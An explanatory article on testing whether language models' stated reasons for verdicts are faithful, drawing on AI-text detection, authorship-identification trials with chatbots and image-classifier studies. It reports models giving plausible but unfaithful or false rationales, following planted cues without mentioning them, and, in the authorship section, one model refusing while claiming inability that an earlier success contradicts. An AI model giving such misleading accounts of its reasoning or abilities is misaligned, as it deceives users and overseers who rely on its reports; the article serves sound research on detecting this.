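# Testing the faithfulness of model rationales on tasks with hidden deciding features

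## What it means for a stated reason to be faithful

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers, either beforehand as step-by-step working (called a chain of thought) or afterward as an explanation. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. One way to test this is to give a model a task whose correct answer the tester knows, such as source attribution (saying who or what produced an item), and compare the model's reasons with evidence about what influenced its answer.

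A model can reach a correct verdict and give an inaccurate explanation for it. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models to judge whether a person or a language model had written each of 16,000 texts, and to explain every verdict. One of the texts was a short account of the ideal gas law by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the same model later judged that text, it correctly answered "machine". Its explanation described "paragraphs" that follow a predictable pattern and "repeated" transitions, among them "This is why" and "If volume is held constant". The text as printed is a single paragraph, and each phrase that GPT-5.5 quoted occurs in it once. A lenient reader might accept the remark about repetition, since "is held constant" appears twice. The correct verdict was probably not luck, because GPT-5.5 was right about 99 percent of the time on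 test sets split evenly between human and machine writing.

Other testers have also found right answers with bad reasons. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three annotators checked the explanations of several models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly recognised 78 of 100 human-written texts, but the annotators rejected its explanations for 37 of the 78. Most of GPT-4o's faulty explanations for correct verdicts relied on vague or irrelevant features. Only about 2 percent cited features that the text lacked or contradicted, so the gas-law case is unusually clear. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her as the author of unpublished drafts but gave justifications she called nonsense.

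Reasons that misdescribe the text are easier to catch than accurate ones that had no effect on the verdict. GPT-5.5 also called the gas-law passage polished, generic and evenly structured, and most readers would probably agree. But the model might have reached the same verdict from the frequency of certain short words and then produced a description that fits machine prose in general. Even a false reason isn't conclusive evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model's internal processing may have registered the passage as repetitive, and that error may have contributed to the verdict. In both cases, determining whether the stated reason affected the verdict requires evidence about the model as well as the text.

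### Faithful and plausible

A model's *rationale* is the set of reasons it states for an answer, before or after giving it. The *real basis* of the answer is the input features, and the computation on them, that caused the model to give it. A rationale is *faithful* when it matches the real basis, and *plausible* when a reader finds it convincing. This distinction follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many researchers conflated the two.

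A rationale can help cause an answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Yuan and colleagues required the answer first and the explanation after it, so the explanation could at best report what caused the answer. A chain of thought can be part of the cause because it is already in the model's input when the model produces its answer, although the answer may not depend on it.

A rationale can be plausible but unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts a finding about how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal steps found something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, working alongside features that carry out addition. When asked how it got the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the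 numbers but not the way the model did it.

A stated reason can also be faithful but poor. Ji and colleagues print a passage beginning "The book were interesting", which a model labelled as machine-written, giving as its reason that machines typically make such grammatical mistakes. Present-day chatbots rarely do, and Ji and colleagues class the explanation as an error. But if correcting the grammar changed the label to "human", the explanation would be an accurate report of why the model gave the original label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can answer wrongly and still explain faithfully how it reached its answer.

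For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg oppose using human judgement of explanations to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring against human-supplied labels, since that rewards a rationale for resembling what the model should have done. By this standard, the 37 explanations that the annotators rejected are good evidence that GPT-4o often gives bad reasons, but much weaker evidence of how often it gives reasons that played no part in its verdict.

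Usefulness to the reader is no better as a measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains itself by highlighting random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. They worry more about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's reasoning. Many researchers also read rationales this way. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a technique for interpreting the model.

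Writers disagree about what "faithful" should mean. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sound, to describe the decision accurately, and to disclose all the relevant causes. The rationale about bad grammar fails the first requirement, whatever caused the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition does not require the reasoning to be good. It suits experimenters better, because intervening on a model can show what caused an answer but not whether the cause was a good reason. Barez and colleagues also offer a test of causal relevance that works under either definition. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant.

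Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A few sentences can only approximate the computation inside a large model, so the two will always diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg think that collecting such counter-examples has become unproductive. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or within a given range of inputs. A rationale is partly faithful if it names three features when only one affected the verdict, or if it names a minor cause and omits the main one.

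### The label, the data and the model

Much confusion in this area comes from mixing up the correct label, the features that distinguish the classes in the data, and the features that a particular model used. For the gas-law passage, the correct label is "machine", which Yuan and colleagues know because they had GPT-5.5 generate the text. The distinguishing features are properties of the human and machine texts, so anyone could look for them by counting words or measuring sentences, without running a detector. The features that GPT-5.5 used are facts about the model, and such counts cannot reveal them.

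Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same point in terms of ground truth, the known answer against which a tester checks a result. Ground truth about the data covers the process that generated the items and the features responsible for their labels. A test of faithfulness needs ground truth about the model, which means the features that influence its predictions, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern.

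Their framework extends an earlier one that used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak and wings. To find out how much the wings matter to a classifier, the experimenter draws the same bird without wings and takes the difference in the classifier's output:

*g* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the wings)

Here *x* is the full picture, *f* is the classifier's score for a class, and *g* is the importance of the wings to that score. Suppose the designer has distinguished two classes by their wings, but the classifier's score hardly changes when the wings are removed. The classifier must then be relying on something else, so an explanation that cited the wings would be true of the classes but unfaithful to the classifier. Removing the wings is a clean test with these drawings because a wingless bird is still an ordinary picture of its kind.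 With natural data, removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, which can itself affect the output.

The distinction limits what one can conclude from correlations. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) compared the attributions made by detector models with the results of stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style. The closer stylometry placed a writer to the Claude or GPT models, the more often the detectors attributed that writer's texts to the lab behind those models. This correlation ties the verdicts to style and counts against the detectors simply falling back on a familiar name. It does not establish which stylistic features the detectors used, because such features tend to vary together and the detectors may have relied on one that nobody measured.

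### Why ordinary tasks hide the difference

On most everyday tasks, a reader has little chance of noticing an unfaithful rationale. For example, a film review that calls the plot tedious and the acting wooden is plainly negative. A model trained on thousands of such reviews can reproduce the reason as easily as the label, and its rationale will probably cite "tedious" and "wooden" whether or not those words affected its verdict. Any reader would expect that reason, so a convincing rationale provides almost no information about the model.

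Some evidence suggests that the gap exists even here. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models may still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every sentiment-bearing word from the input. A rationale that cites only those words therefore leaves something out. The result does not prove that the words had no effect when they were present, because other cues, such as the subject of the review, may have stood in for them. Barez and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted a cue that models followed but never mentioned.

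### A human precedent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic evidence that people's stated reasons can also omit what influenced their choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was of the best quality, and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but participants preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers raised it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, such as the knit or sheerness of a stocking, rather than by remembering how they made it. In several other experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences as the participants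 reported, which suggests that the participants had no better source of information.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could never report accurately. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics of introspection mistakenly test whether people can report the causes of a mental process, when introspection is of the process itself. This objection matters for theories of the mind but has little force against a test of faithfulness, because the real basis of a verdict includes its causes by definition.

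The comparison with outsiders also applies to language models. If a person or a second model that sees only the text and the verdict writes the same rationale as the detector, the detector's rationale is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings. The rationale may still be correct. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's reports are right when the obvious cause is the real one, and the same should hold for a model that explains its verdict on a film review. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, because they generate an explanation in the same way as any other text. Experiments are needed to test whether that is true of every model.

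### Three kinds of test

Researchers cannot yet directly observe the real basis of a large model's verdict, so they have to infer it using assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that if a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs, it reasoned similarly on both. Tests that score separate parts of the input also assume that each part contributes independently of the others. That assumption fails when two phrases in a passage would each be enough to produce the verdict "machine", because deleting either one alone leaves the verdict unchanged even though both contribute to it. The main methods differ in where they intervene.

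A perturbation test removes, masks or scrambles part of the input and measures how much the verdict or its probability changes. If a model's rationale for the verdict "machine" cites certain transitions, removing them should make that verdict less likely.

A counterfactual test changes one feature to another specific value while keeping the input natural, for instance by correcting the grammar of the passage about the book. It then compares the verdicts and rationales before and after the change. If the change alters the verdict, a faithful rationale should mention the feature.

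A probing test trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as repetitiveness from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A probe can detect a property that doesn't influence the model's answer, so researchers may also use steering. They strengthen or remove the direction in the activations that represents the property and check whether the answer changes.

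## Why use tasks whose answer is known but whose deciding features are not

Researchers can run such tests on any task, including film reviews, but the tests are most useful on a hidden-ground-truth task, where the tester knows the correct label but nobody knows in advance which features indicate it. For example, Yuan and colleagues knew the source of the gas-law passage but had no list of the properties that distinguish GPT-5.5's prose from a person's.

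An item's label depends on how the item was produced, not on anyone's opinion. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of human-written and machine-written passages. If nothing in the model's input differs between the two classes, the model will be right half the time on average, whatever rule it follows. A model that keeps scoring 80 percent must be responding to something that does differ. Luck is easy to exclude, since guessing gets 60 or more of 100 items right only about 3 percent of the time, and 80 or more almost never. The difference may still be an uninteresting one, such as passage length.

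There are no agreed reasons for judging a text human or machine-written that a model could simply repeat, as there are for judging the sentiment of a film review. Models do have stock phrases for the task, as when GPT-5.5 called the passage polished and generic, but nobody has established that these phrases describe what separates human from machine writing. A claim such as "The transitions are repetitive" could therefore be false. A tester can check whether transitions repeat more often in machine writing and whether the model's verdicts vary with that repetition.

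### How much accuracy one feature can explain

The labels alone are enough to reject many stated reasons. Suppose that repetitive transitions occur in a share *p* of the machine passages and a share *q* of the human ones, and that the classes are equally common. Any rule that uses only this feature comes down to two numbers: the probability *a* of answering "machine" when the feature is present, and the probability *b* of answering "machine" when it is absent. The expected accuracy of the rule is

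½[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] + ½[*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

The first bracket is the share of machine passages that the rule gets right, and the second is the share of human ones. Because *a* and *b* are probabilities, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the accuracy cannot exceed

½ + ½|*p* − *q*|

For example, suppose *p* is 0.60 and *q* is 0.45. Then 300 of 500 machine passages and 225 of 500 human passages have repetitive transitions. The best rule based on this feature answers "machine" whenever it is present. That rule correctly labels the 300 machine passages that have the feature and the 275 human passages that lack it, for an accuracy of 57.5 percent. Repetitive transitions alone therefore cannot explain a model's score of 80 percent. For the rule to reach that score, *p* and *q* would have to differ by at least 0.60, as with 0.80 and 0.20.

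The tester estimates *p* and *q* from a sample, so the ceiling has a margin of error. With 500 passages in each class, the range is about 54 to 61 percent, still far below 80 percent.

The ceiling refutes the claim that the feature decided the verdicts by itself. The feature may still have contributed, because a combination of features can determine the answer even when each is useless alone. Suppose every machine passage has either long sentences or rare words but never both, while every human passage has both or neither. If each pattern is equally common within its class, each feature occurs in half of the passages in each class and alone permits only 50 percent accuracy. A rule that uses both features is always right. Real prose is never so tidy, but because features can combine in this way, a tester cannot just add up their separate ceilings.

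### Several stated features at once

Most rationales cite more than one feature. To test the features together, the tester lists all those the model cites across the items, defines each one, and has people mark whether it is present in each item, even where the model did not mention it. These coders must not see the labels or the model's verdicts, because someone who knows that a machine wrote a passage will probably find more repetition in it. The tester then fits a simple classifier to the coded features of some items and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the classifier is right 60 percent of the time and the model 80 percent, the stated features, as coded, do not account for the model's success.

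Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, ran a check of this form on suspected explanations instead of stated ones. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, and tested whether ordinary differences between the patients could explain the networks' success. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the networks exceeded 0.95. Two more flexible classifiers did no better with the same facts, so the first is unlikely to have missed a useful combination of them.

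The coded features may also score low because the coders and the model use "repetitive" in different senses. One remedy is to have the model do the coding itself, in a fresh conversation that contains neither the label nor its earlier verdict.

A classifier that matches the model's accuracy may get different items right. Two judges who each score 80 percent and err independently will agree on 68 percent of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement has to be well above 68 percent before it suggests a common basis. The items the model gets wrong are the most informative, because they distinguish predicting the model's verdict from predicting the correct label. If a classifier built on the stated features makes the same mistakes, those features predict the model's verdicts as well as the correct labels. Some shared mistakes will come from items that are hard for any judge, so the tester should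 compare the result with that of a classifier built on other features.

Even close agreement does not prove that the model used the features it cited. If machine-written passages have both longer sentences and fewer contractions, a classifier that measures sentence length will agree with a model that responds to contractions. To find out which feature the model uses, an experimenter has to change one and leave the other alone.

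### Three examples from images

Image recognition researchers encountered hidden deciding features before chatbots existed. Their networks gave no rationales, so people proposed possible reasons as they tried to work out which features the networks had found.

One example is a person's sex, which ophthalmologists did not expect to be able to tell from a photograph of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network that did so with an AUC of 0.97 on two separate groups of patients. An AUC of 0.97 does not mean 97 percent accuracy. In a later study by Korot and colleagues, reviewed in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a model with an AUC of 0.93 had an accuracy of 86.5 percent, which fell to 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere.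 Poplin and colleagues also mapped the regions that mattered most, and the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But they made the maps with smaller, separately trained networks, so the maps are weak evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

Ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the distance between the optic disc and the centre of vision to traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network, which identified sex correctly 82.9 percent of the time, and used it to test several ideas. One was that the network might be detecting a mosaic pattern in women's retinas, produced because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so their retinas should have lacked the mosaic and been classified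 as male. The network classified 33 of 36 as female, and Dieck and colleagues dropped the idea.

They did find that the angles between certain blood vessels differ between the sexes. But 210 people averaged only 54 percent on an online quiz after a tutorial on visible cues such as this angle. That score may reflect how well people judge angles by eye more than how useful the angle is. Software measures such features better, and Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements of features such as vessel angles, disc shape and colour. They report 80.4 percent accuracy, though their methods section suggests that the figure is an AUC of about 0.80. Their 1,653 participants all came from one Japanese island, so the comparison with Poplin and colleagues' 0.97 is loose. Still, the gap is wide,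 and Yamashita and colleagues still call the deciding features "elusive".

It is similarly unclear how the X-ray networks of Gichoya and colleagues identify a patient's race. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell race from an X-ray, yet the networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, blanking any one of nine squares of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, because the other squares carried enough of the same signal.

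Later work identified parts of that signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey, and a model could still identify race from these counts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to the technical conditions under which hospitals take the images. Those conditions are unlikely to explain the whole signal, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that their networks also performed well when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that most of the signal in MRI scans of the heart came from outside the heart, including from the fat under the skin.

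The closest example to source attribution for text is identifying which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with images from three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network achieved 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent.

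Liu and He asked these participants which patterns they had relied on. Six named "people" as a sign of YFCC, although all three collections contain pictures of people, and one participant named it as a sign of DataComp. Participants named "product" for both CC and DataComp. Others mentioned white backgrounds for DataComp, which Liu and He accept as a real cue. But this cue alone could not explain the network's score, because a rule based on a yes/no feature can give only two different answers. With three equally common classes, such a rule always misses one class, so its accuracy cannot exceed 66.7 percent.

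Researchers disagree about which features the network used. Liu and He blurred the images or added noise, retrained the network each time, and still got 75 to 81 percent accuracy. They inferred that it was not relying mainly on technical traces. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each. The classifiers reached 64 to 66 percent accuracy with machine-written captions, 71 to 73 percent with outlines of objects, and 48.5 percent with the average colour of the image, compared with 82.0 percent with the full images. They concluded that the collections differ substantially in content.

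*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that the networks rely heavily on resolution. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves traces that blur and noise do not remove. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks 1,000 artificial textures containing no objects, at a size common in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were at a size typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

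These results are compatible. Captions preserve little or no trace of resolution, so content must separate the collections to some extent. The textures have no content, so the networks that Saleknia and Sabokrou tested must respond to resolution. A simple classifier trained on content features reached 67 percent accuracy, which suggests that content matters more than Saleknia and Sabokrou think. They rely on a weaker result, in which grouping the images by the same features without using the labels matched the collections only 47 percent of the time, but such grouping picks out the most prominent similarities. Their results also don't establish what Liu and He's network did, because their networks learned from 10,000 images per collection and Liu and He's learned from a million. Zeng and colleagues' experiments show which information could separate the collections, but a test of faithfulness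 requires direct evidence about trained networks, which the textures provide.

### What a good task needs

A good task needs certain labels, a model that performs above chance, balanced confounds, and items that the model has not memorised.

Labels are most certain when the tester makes the items. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and made the false conclusions by changing one element of the true ones. It is harder to be certain that a person wrote a text. Anything published since chatbots became common may be partly machine-written, while older texts differ in date from machine-written ones and are more likely to be in the model's training data. The tester therefore needs a record of where each text came from. The race labels used by Gichoya and colleagues, who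 treat race as a social category, are certain only as records of how patients described themselves.

The model must also score significantly above chance on items that the tester did not use to choose the prompt. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a set where half the conclusions were valid, so it scored exactly 50 percent. If such a model justified a "yes" by citing a particular premise, that premise would not explain the answer, because the model would have answered "yes" anyway.

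To balance confounds, the tester matches the classes on features such as topic, length and formatting, then trains a classifier on those features alone and confirms that it scores near chance. Villuri and colleagues did this unusually thoroughly in a second task, where a model reads a list of moves across a grid and judges a statement about where they end. Each false endpoint was the true endpoint of another list, so true and false endpoints had the same distribution. A classifier given only the endpoint had an AUC of exactly 0.500. In their logic task, word overlap alone gave an AUC of 0.76. The tester should also hold out whole groups of items, such as all the texts by one author, so that a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the group.

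Such checks cover only the confounds people have thought of, as the dispute over resolution shows. A missed confound would undermine a claim that the model has a skill, but it doesn't necessarily invalidate a test of faithfulness. If a model attributes a passage to a machine because the passage is short, and its rationale gives that as the reason, the rationale is faithful. A tester who cannot balance a confound should at least record it for each item and include it among the candidate features.

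Memorisation is a problem because a model that recognises a passage can name its author without using the style. Liu and He ruled it out for their network by splitting a single image collection at random into three parts as a control. The network could perfectly memorise up to 10,000 images from each part but scored 33 percent, the chance rate, on new images, so memorising training images cannot produce high accuracy on unseen ones. Testers of commercial chatbots usually don't know what was in the training data, but they can use unpublished or newly written items, or look for signs of recall, as Hicke and Mimno did for literary texts.

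### Scoring without a list of right reasons

A tester can check whether a rationale is faithful without knowing the deciding features, by comparing the rationale with the model's behaviour. The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues works this way and requires no theory of what ought to separate the classes.

In their test with Turner syndrome, Dieck and colleagues rejected one explanation of their network's verdicts without knowing the correct one. The same reasoning applies to a language model that gives repetitive transitions as its only reason for answering "machine". If that were the whole basis, it should give the same answer for every passage with such transitions. If it labels a third of those passages human, something else must also be affecting its verdicts. We can conclude this without knowing how human and machine prose actually differ.

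The objection has some force against vague rationales. "It reads like AI" implies nothing about how the model will treat other passages, so no test can refute it. Testers should count such answers separately, because otherwise a model could avoid failing by being vague. A specific reason is also easier to reject than to confirm, since a reason that survives testing may only be correlated with the real basis for the model's decision. And a crude test can miss a small but real cause and wrongly mark a faithful rationale as unfaithful. To find out how often that happens, experimenters need cases where they know the real basis, which they can create by planting a cue or a rule.

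## What models say when they identify the source of a text or image

Most of the evidence on how models explain an attribution comes from people who asked a model where a text or image came from and then asked for a reason. They rarely altered the input or looked inside the model, so they could check the reason only against the item and what they knew about its origin. Models also change quickly, so a finding about a model from 2024 may not hold for one from late 2026.

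### Naming the author of an unpublished text

In April 2026 Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, 125 words from the draft of a column about a foreign political television series and asked who wrote them. The model named her as the most likely author. She had switched off the chatbot's memory and was using its private mode. To check that the model was not identifying her from her account, she had a friend run the test on his own computer and repeated it herself through the API, which bypasses the chat application. The model named her both times.

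A political column narrows the field of possible authors, so Piper tried other genres and compared Claude with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. She reported these guesses in The Argument:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
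| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | Piper | K. J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

Claude needed about 500 words of the fantasy novel to identify its author, and it identified a college applicant only after a more insistent prompt. A week earlier, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. Piper chose the samples herself and gave no overall success rate, but luck can't plausibly explain the results because the possible answers include every published writer.

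Piper called the justifications "often absolute nonsense". Claude supported its verdict on the film review by claiming that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement with which Piper is associated, famously love the film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT wrote that the college essay clearly came from someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Piper thinks the models detect tiny habits of prose and then make up an account of how they deduced the author.

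Piper may be right, but both reasons may have influenced the models' answers more than they seem to have. The essay describes a school debate and says that debating taught its author to explain connections between fields such as economics and philosophy. Piper concedes that the models could have reasoned from the debating, in which case ChatGPT's remark would be an inaccurate description of a cue it did use. The claim about the film could also be false of effective altruists and still reflect an association that made Claude more likely to name her.

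One reader of the article asked Claude 4.6 about this, and it answered that it does not remember how it reached a verdict and constructs the most plausible explanation afterwards. This agrees with Piper's view, but it is also a self-report, so there is no more reason to trust it than the self-reports it discredits.

Other writers repeated the test on Opus 4.7. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle. The model named her from 1,441 words of an old manuscript, 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that the model reliably named him too, although he considers himself a very minor internet figure. In a separate chat, the same model responded that it had no information about him. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*,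 argues that the danger is mostly to well-known writers, and some failures fit this argument. One blogger gave Claude a full draft, internet access and a hint about where the draft would appear, but Claude could not name its author.

The model also failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their real names, but its wrong guesses were people in the same social circle. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. Given further passages, it guessed other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their friends.

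### The guessing game as a rival explanation

Another possibility, which a reader raised under Piper's article, is that Opus 4.7 guesses people who are known to play this game. Piper regularly asks new chatbots to identify her writing, and records of this may have entered the training data. When the same unusual request arrives with a text that sounds a little like her, she is a good guess even if the prose fits someone else better. Bayes' rule shows how this could work for two candidate authors, *A* and *B*:

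P(*A* | text) / P(*B* | text) = [P(text | *A*) / P(text | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better the text fits *A*, and the second measures how much more likely *A* was to be the author before anyone read the text. Suppose a passage fits another writer five times as well as it fits Piper, but the request alone makes Piper fifty times as likely as that writer to be the author. Piper is then the best guess, by ten to one. A rationale that discussed only her prose would leave out the main cause of the verdict.

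This cannot be the whole explanation, since the model also named McArdle and Stevens, and one tester who sent the request without a writing sample did not get his own name back. It is harder to dismiss the broader explanation that people who paste in a draft and ask for its author are usually testing their own work, and that many of them are publicly known. To measure the effect, a tester could send Piper's request with passages by comparable essayists and count how often the model wrongly answers "Piper".

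Other parts of the input can have a similar influence. When one reader tried Piper's text, the model first gave several wrong names. The reader noticed that most of them appeared in a list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly answered "Piper".

A blogger asked Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses at the author of each of five of his posts. It ranked him first every time, but the other names all belonged to his online community or its fringes, and some of those people write quite differently from him. The model may have recognised the community and used the subject to choose among its members, or it may have recognised him at once and filled the list with his associates. Its explanations did not settle which, and some cited earlier posts of his on subjects he was fairly sure he had never written about.

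Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, did worse in informal tests. Users reported many more refusals, and one person whom Opus 4.7 had identified got no correct answers from Opus 4.8. Another user needed four turns to get any names from it, and the first twenty did not include the user's own, although Opus 4.7 had succeeded with the same prompt. Opus 4.8 had already identified that user from 500 words of a different draft. Its refusals typically included a claim that it could not do the task, which that success contradicts. Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hold back or it had become less capable in general.

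*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports that later models, current in November 2026, named many human authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates.

### How often the reasons look wrong

Ji and colleagues counted how often six models from 2024 gave bad reasons: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and a large and a small version of both Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. They took 1,000 human-written texts from an existing collection, wrote a prompt to match the theme, structure and style of each, and had all six models respond to every prompt. Each model then judged whether texts came from a person or a machine, giving its answer before its explanation. Three of the researchers, all undergraduates in computer science, marked samples of the explanations as accurate or inaccurate, and their marks agreed closely.

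For the three models with detailed results, the marks on correct verdicts were as follows, out of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written texts:

| Model | Human texts identified | Explanations rejected | Machine texts identified | Explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 37 | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 23 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen2 72B | 69 | 19 | 60 | 24 |

GPT-4o identified the most human-written texts, but annotators rejected the largest share of its explanations for them, so better detection did not come with better explanations. When GPT-4o's verdict was wrong, annotators rejected an even larger share, 48 of 58. This is partly a result of the method, because annotators will hesitate to call an argument for the wrong answer accurate.

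Ji and colleagues sorted the rejected explanations into three types:

- **Inaccurate features** are vague, superficial or misread characteristics. One model took technical vocabulary as a sign of machine writing, although a human expert could have used it.
- **Hallucinations** are features that the text lacks or contradicts. One model claimed that a passage about using RNA interference to suppress specific genetic sequences had little technical depth.
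- **Incorrect reasoning** starts from a relevant feature and draws the wrong conclusion. One explanation said that a formal tone suggests a human author, added that machines can imitate it, and concluded that a machine had written the text.

Inaccurate features accounted for 89 to 96 percent of rejected explanations for correct verdicts, depending on the model, and hallucinations for 2 to 6 percent. When the verdict was wrong, hallucinations accounted for 10 to 19 percent of rejected explanations. The categories are open to dispute. In one printed example of a hallucination, a model calls a passage repetitive because it repeats "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". "Breakthrough" occurs only once, but "gravitational waves" does occur twice in two sentences.

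The researchers also let the models answer "undecided" when a text had characteristics of both sources. They report that detection improved by 5.6 percent on average and explanation errors fell by 13.3 percent. Not forcing the models to guess probably prevents some strained explanations. But the scoring also changed, because "undecided" counted as correct when the annotators, who knew the source, voted for it. Part of the improvement may therefore only show that the models and the annotators found the same texts ambiguous.

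The annotators judged whether each explanation was logical, relevant to the text and accurate about its distinguishing features, but not whether it was faithful. Among the explanations they rejected for GPT-4o's correct verdicts, the largest group (43 percent) misused logical or emotional qualities of the text. A typical mistake was to treat mixed emotions as proof of a human author. If GPT-4o did lean towards "human" whenever a passage had emotional depth, such explanations were faithful.

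### Recognising texts by models

In Ji and colleagues' tests, models were generally better at telling their own texts from human ones than at telling other models' texts from human ones. Picking out their own texts from those of other models is harder. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from that year, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, which made two sets of 1,000 texts.

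Bai and colleagues asked each of ten models whether it had written a given text. A model could score 90 percent by always answering "no", but the average score was 82 percent for short texts and 72 percent for long ones. GPT-5, Grok 4 and two others almost never answered "yes", while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half the texts. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about the rate for guessing.

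However, 97.7 percent of the guesses for the longer texts went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. Bai and colleagues could read the reasoning of four of the models, which often described these families as top-tier and linked them with good writing. A habit of crediting good prose to famous models would explain the guesses better than any fine detail of style. Ignorance of the candidates would not explain them, since every model except GLM-4.5 could correctly name its own family when asked.

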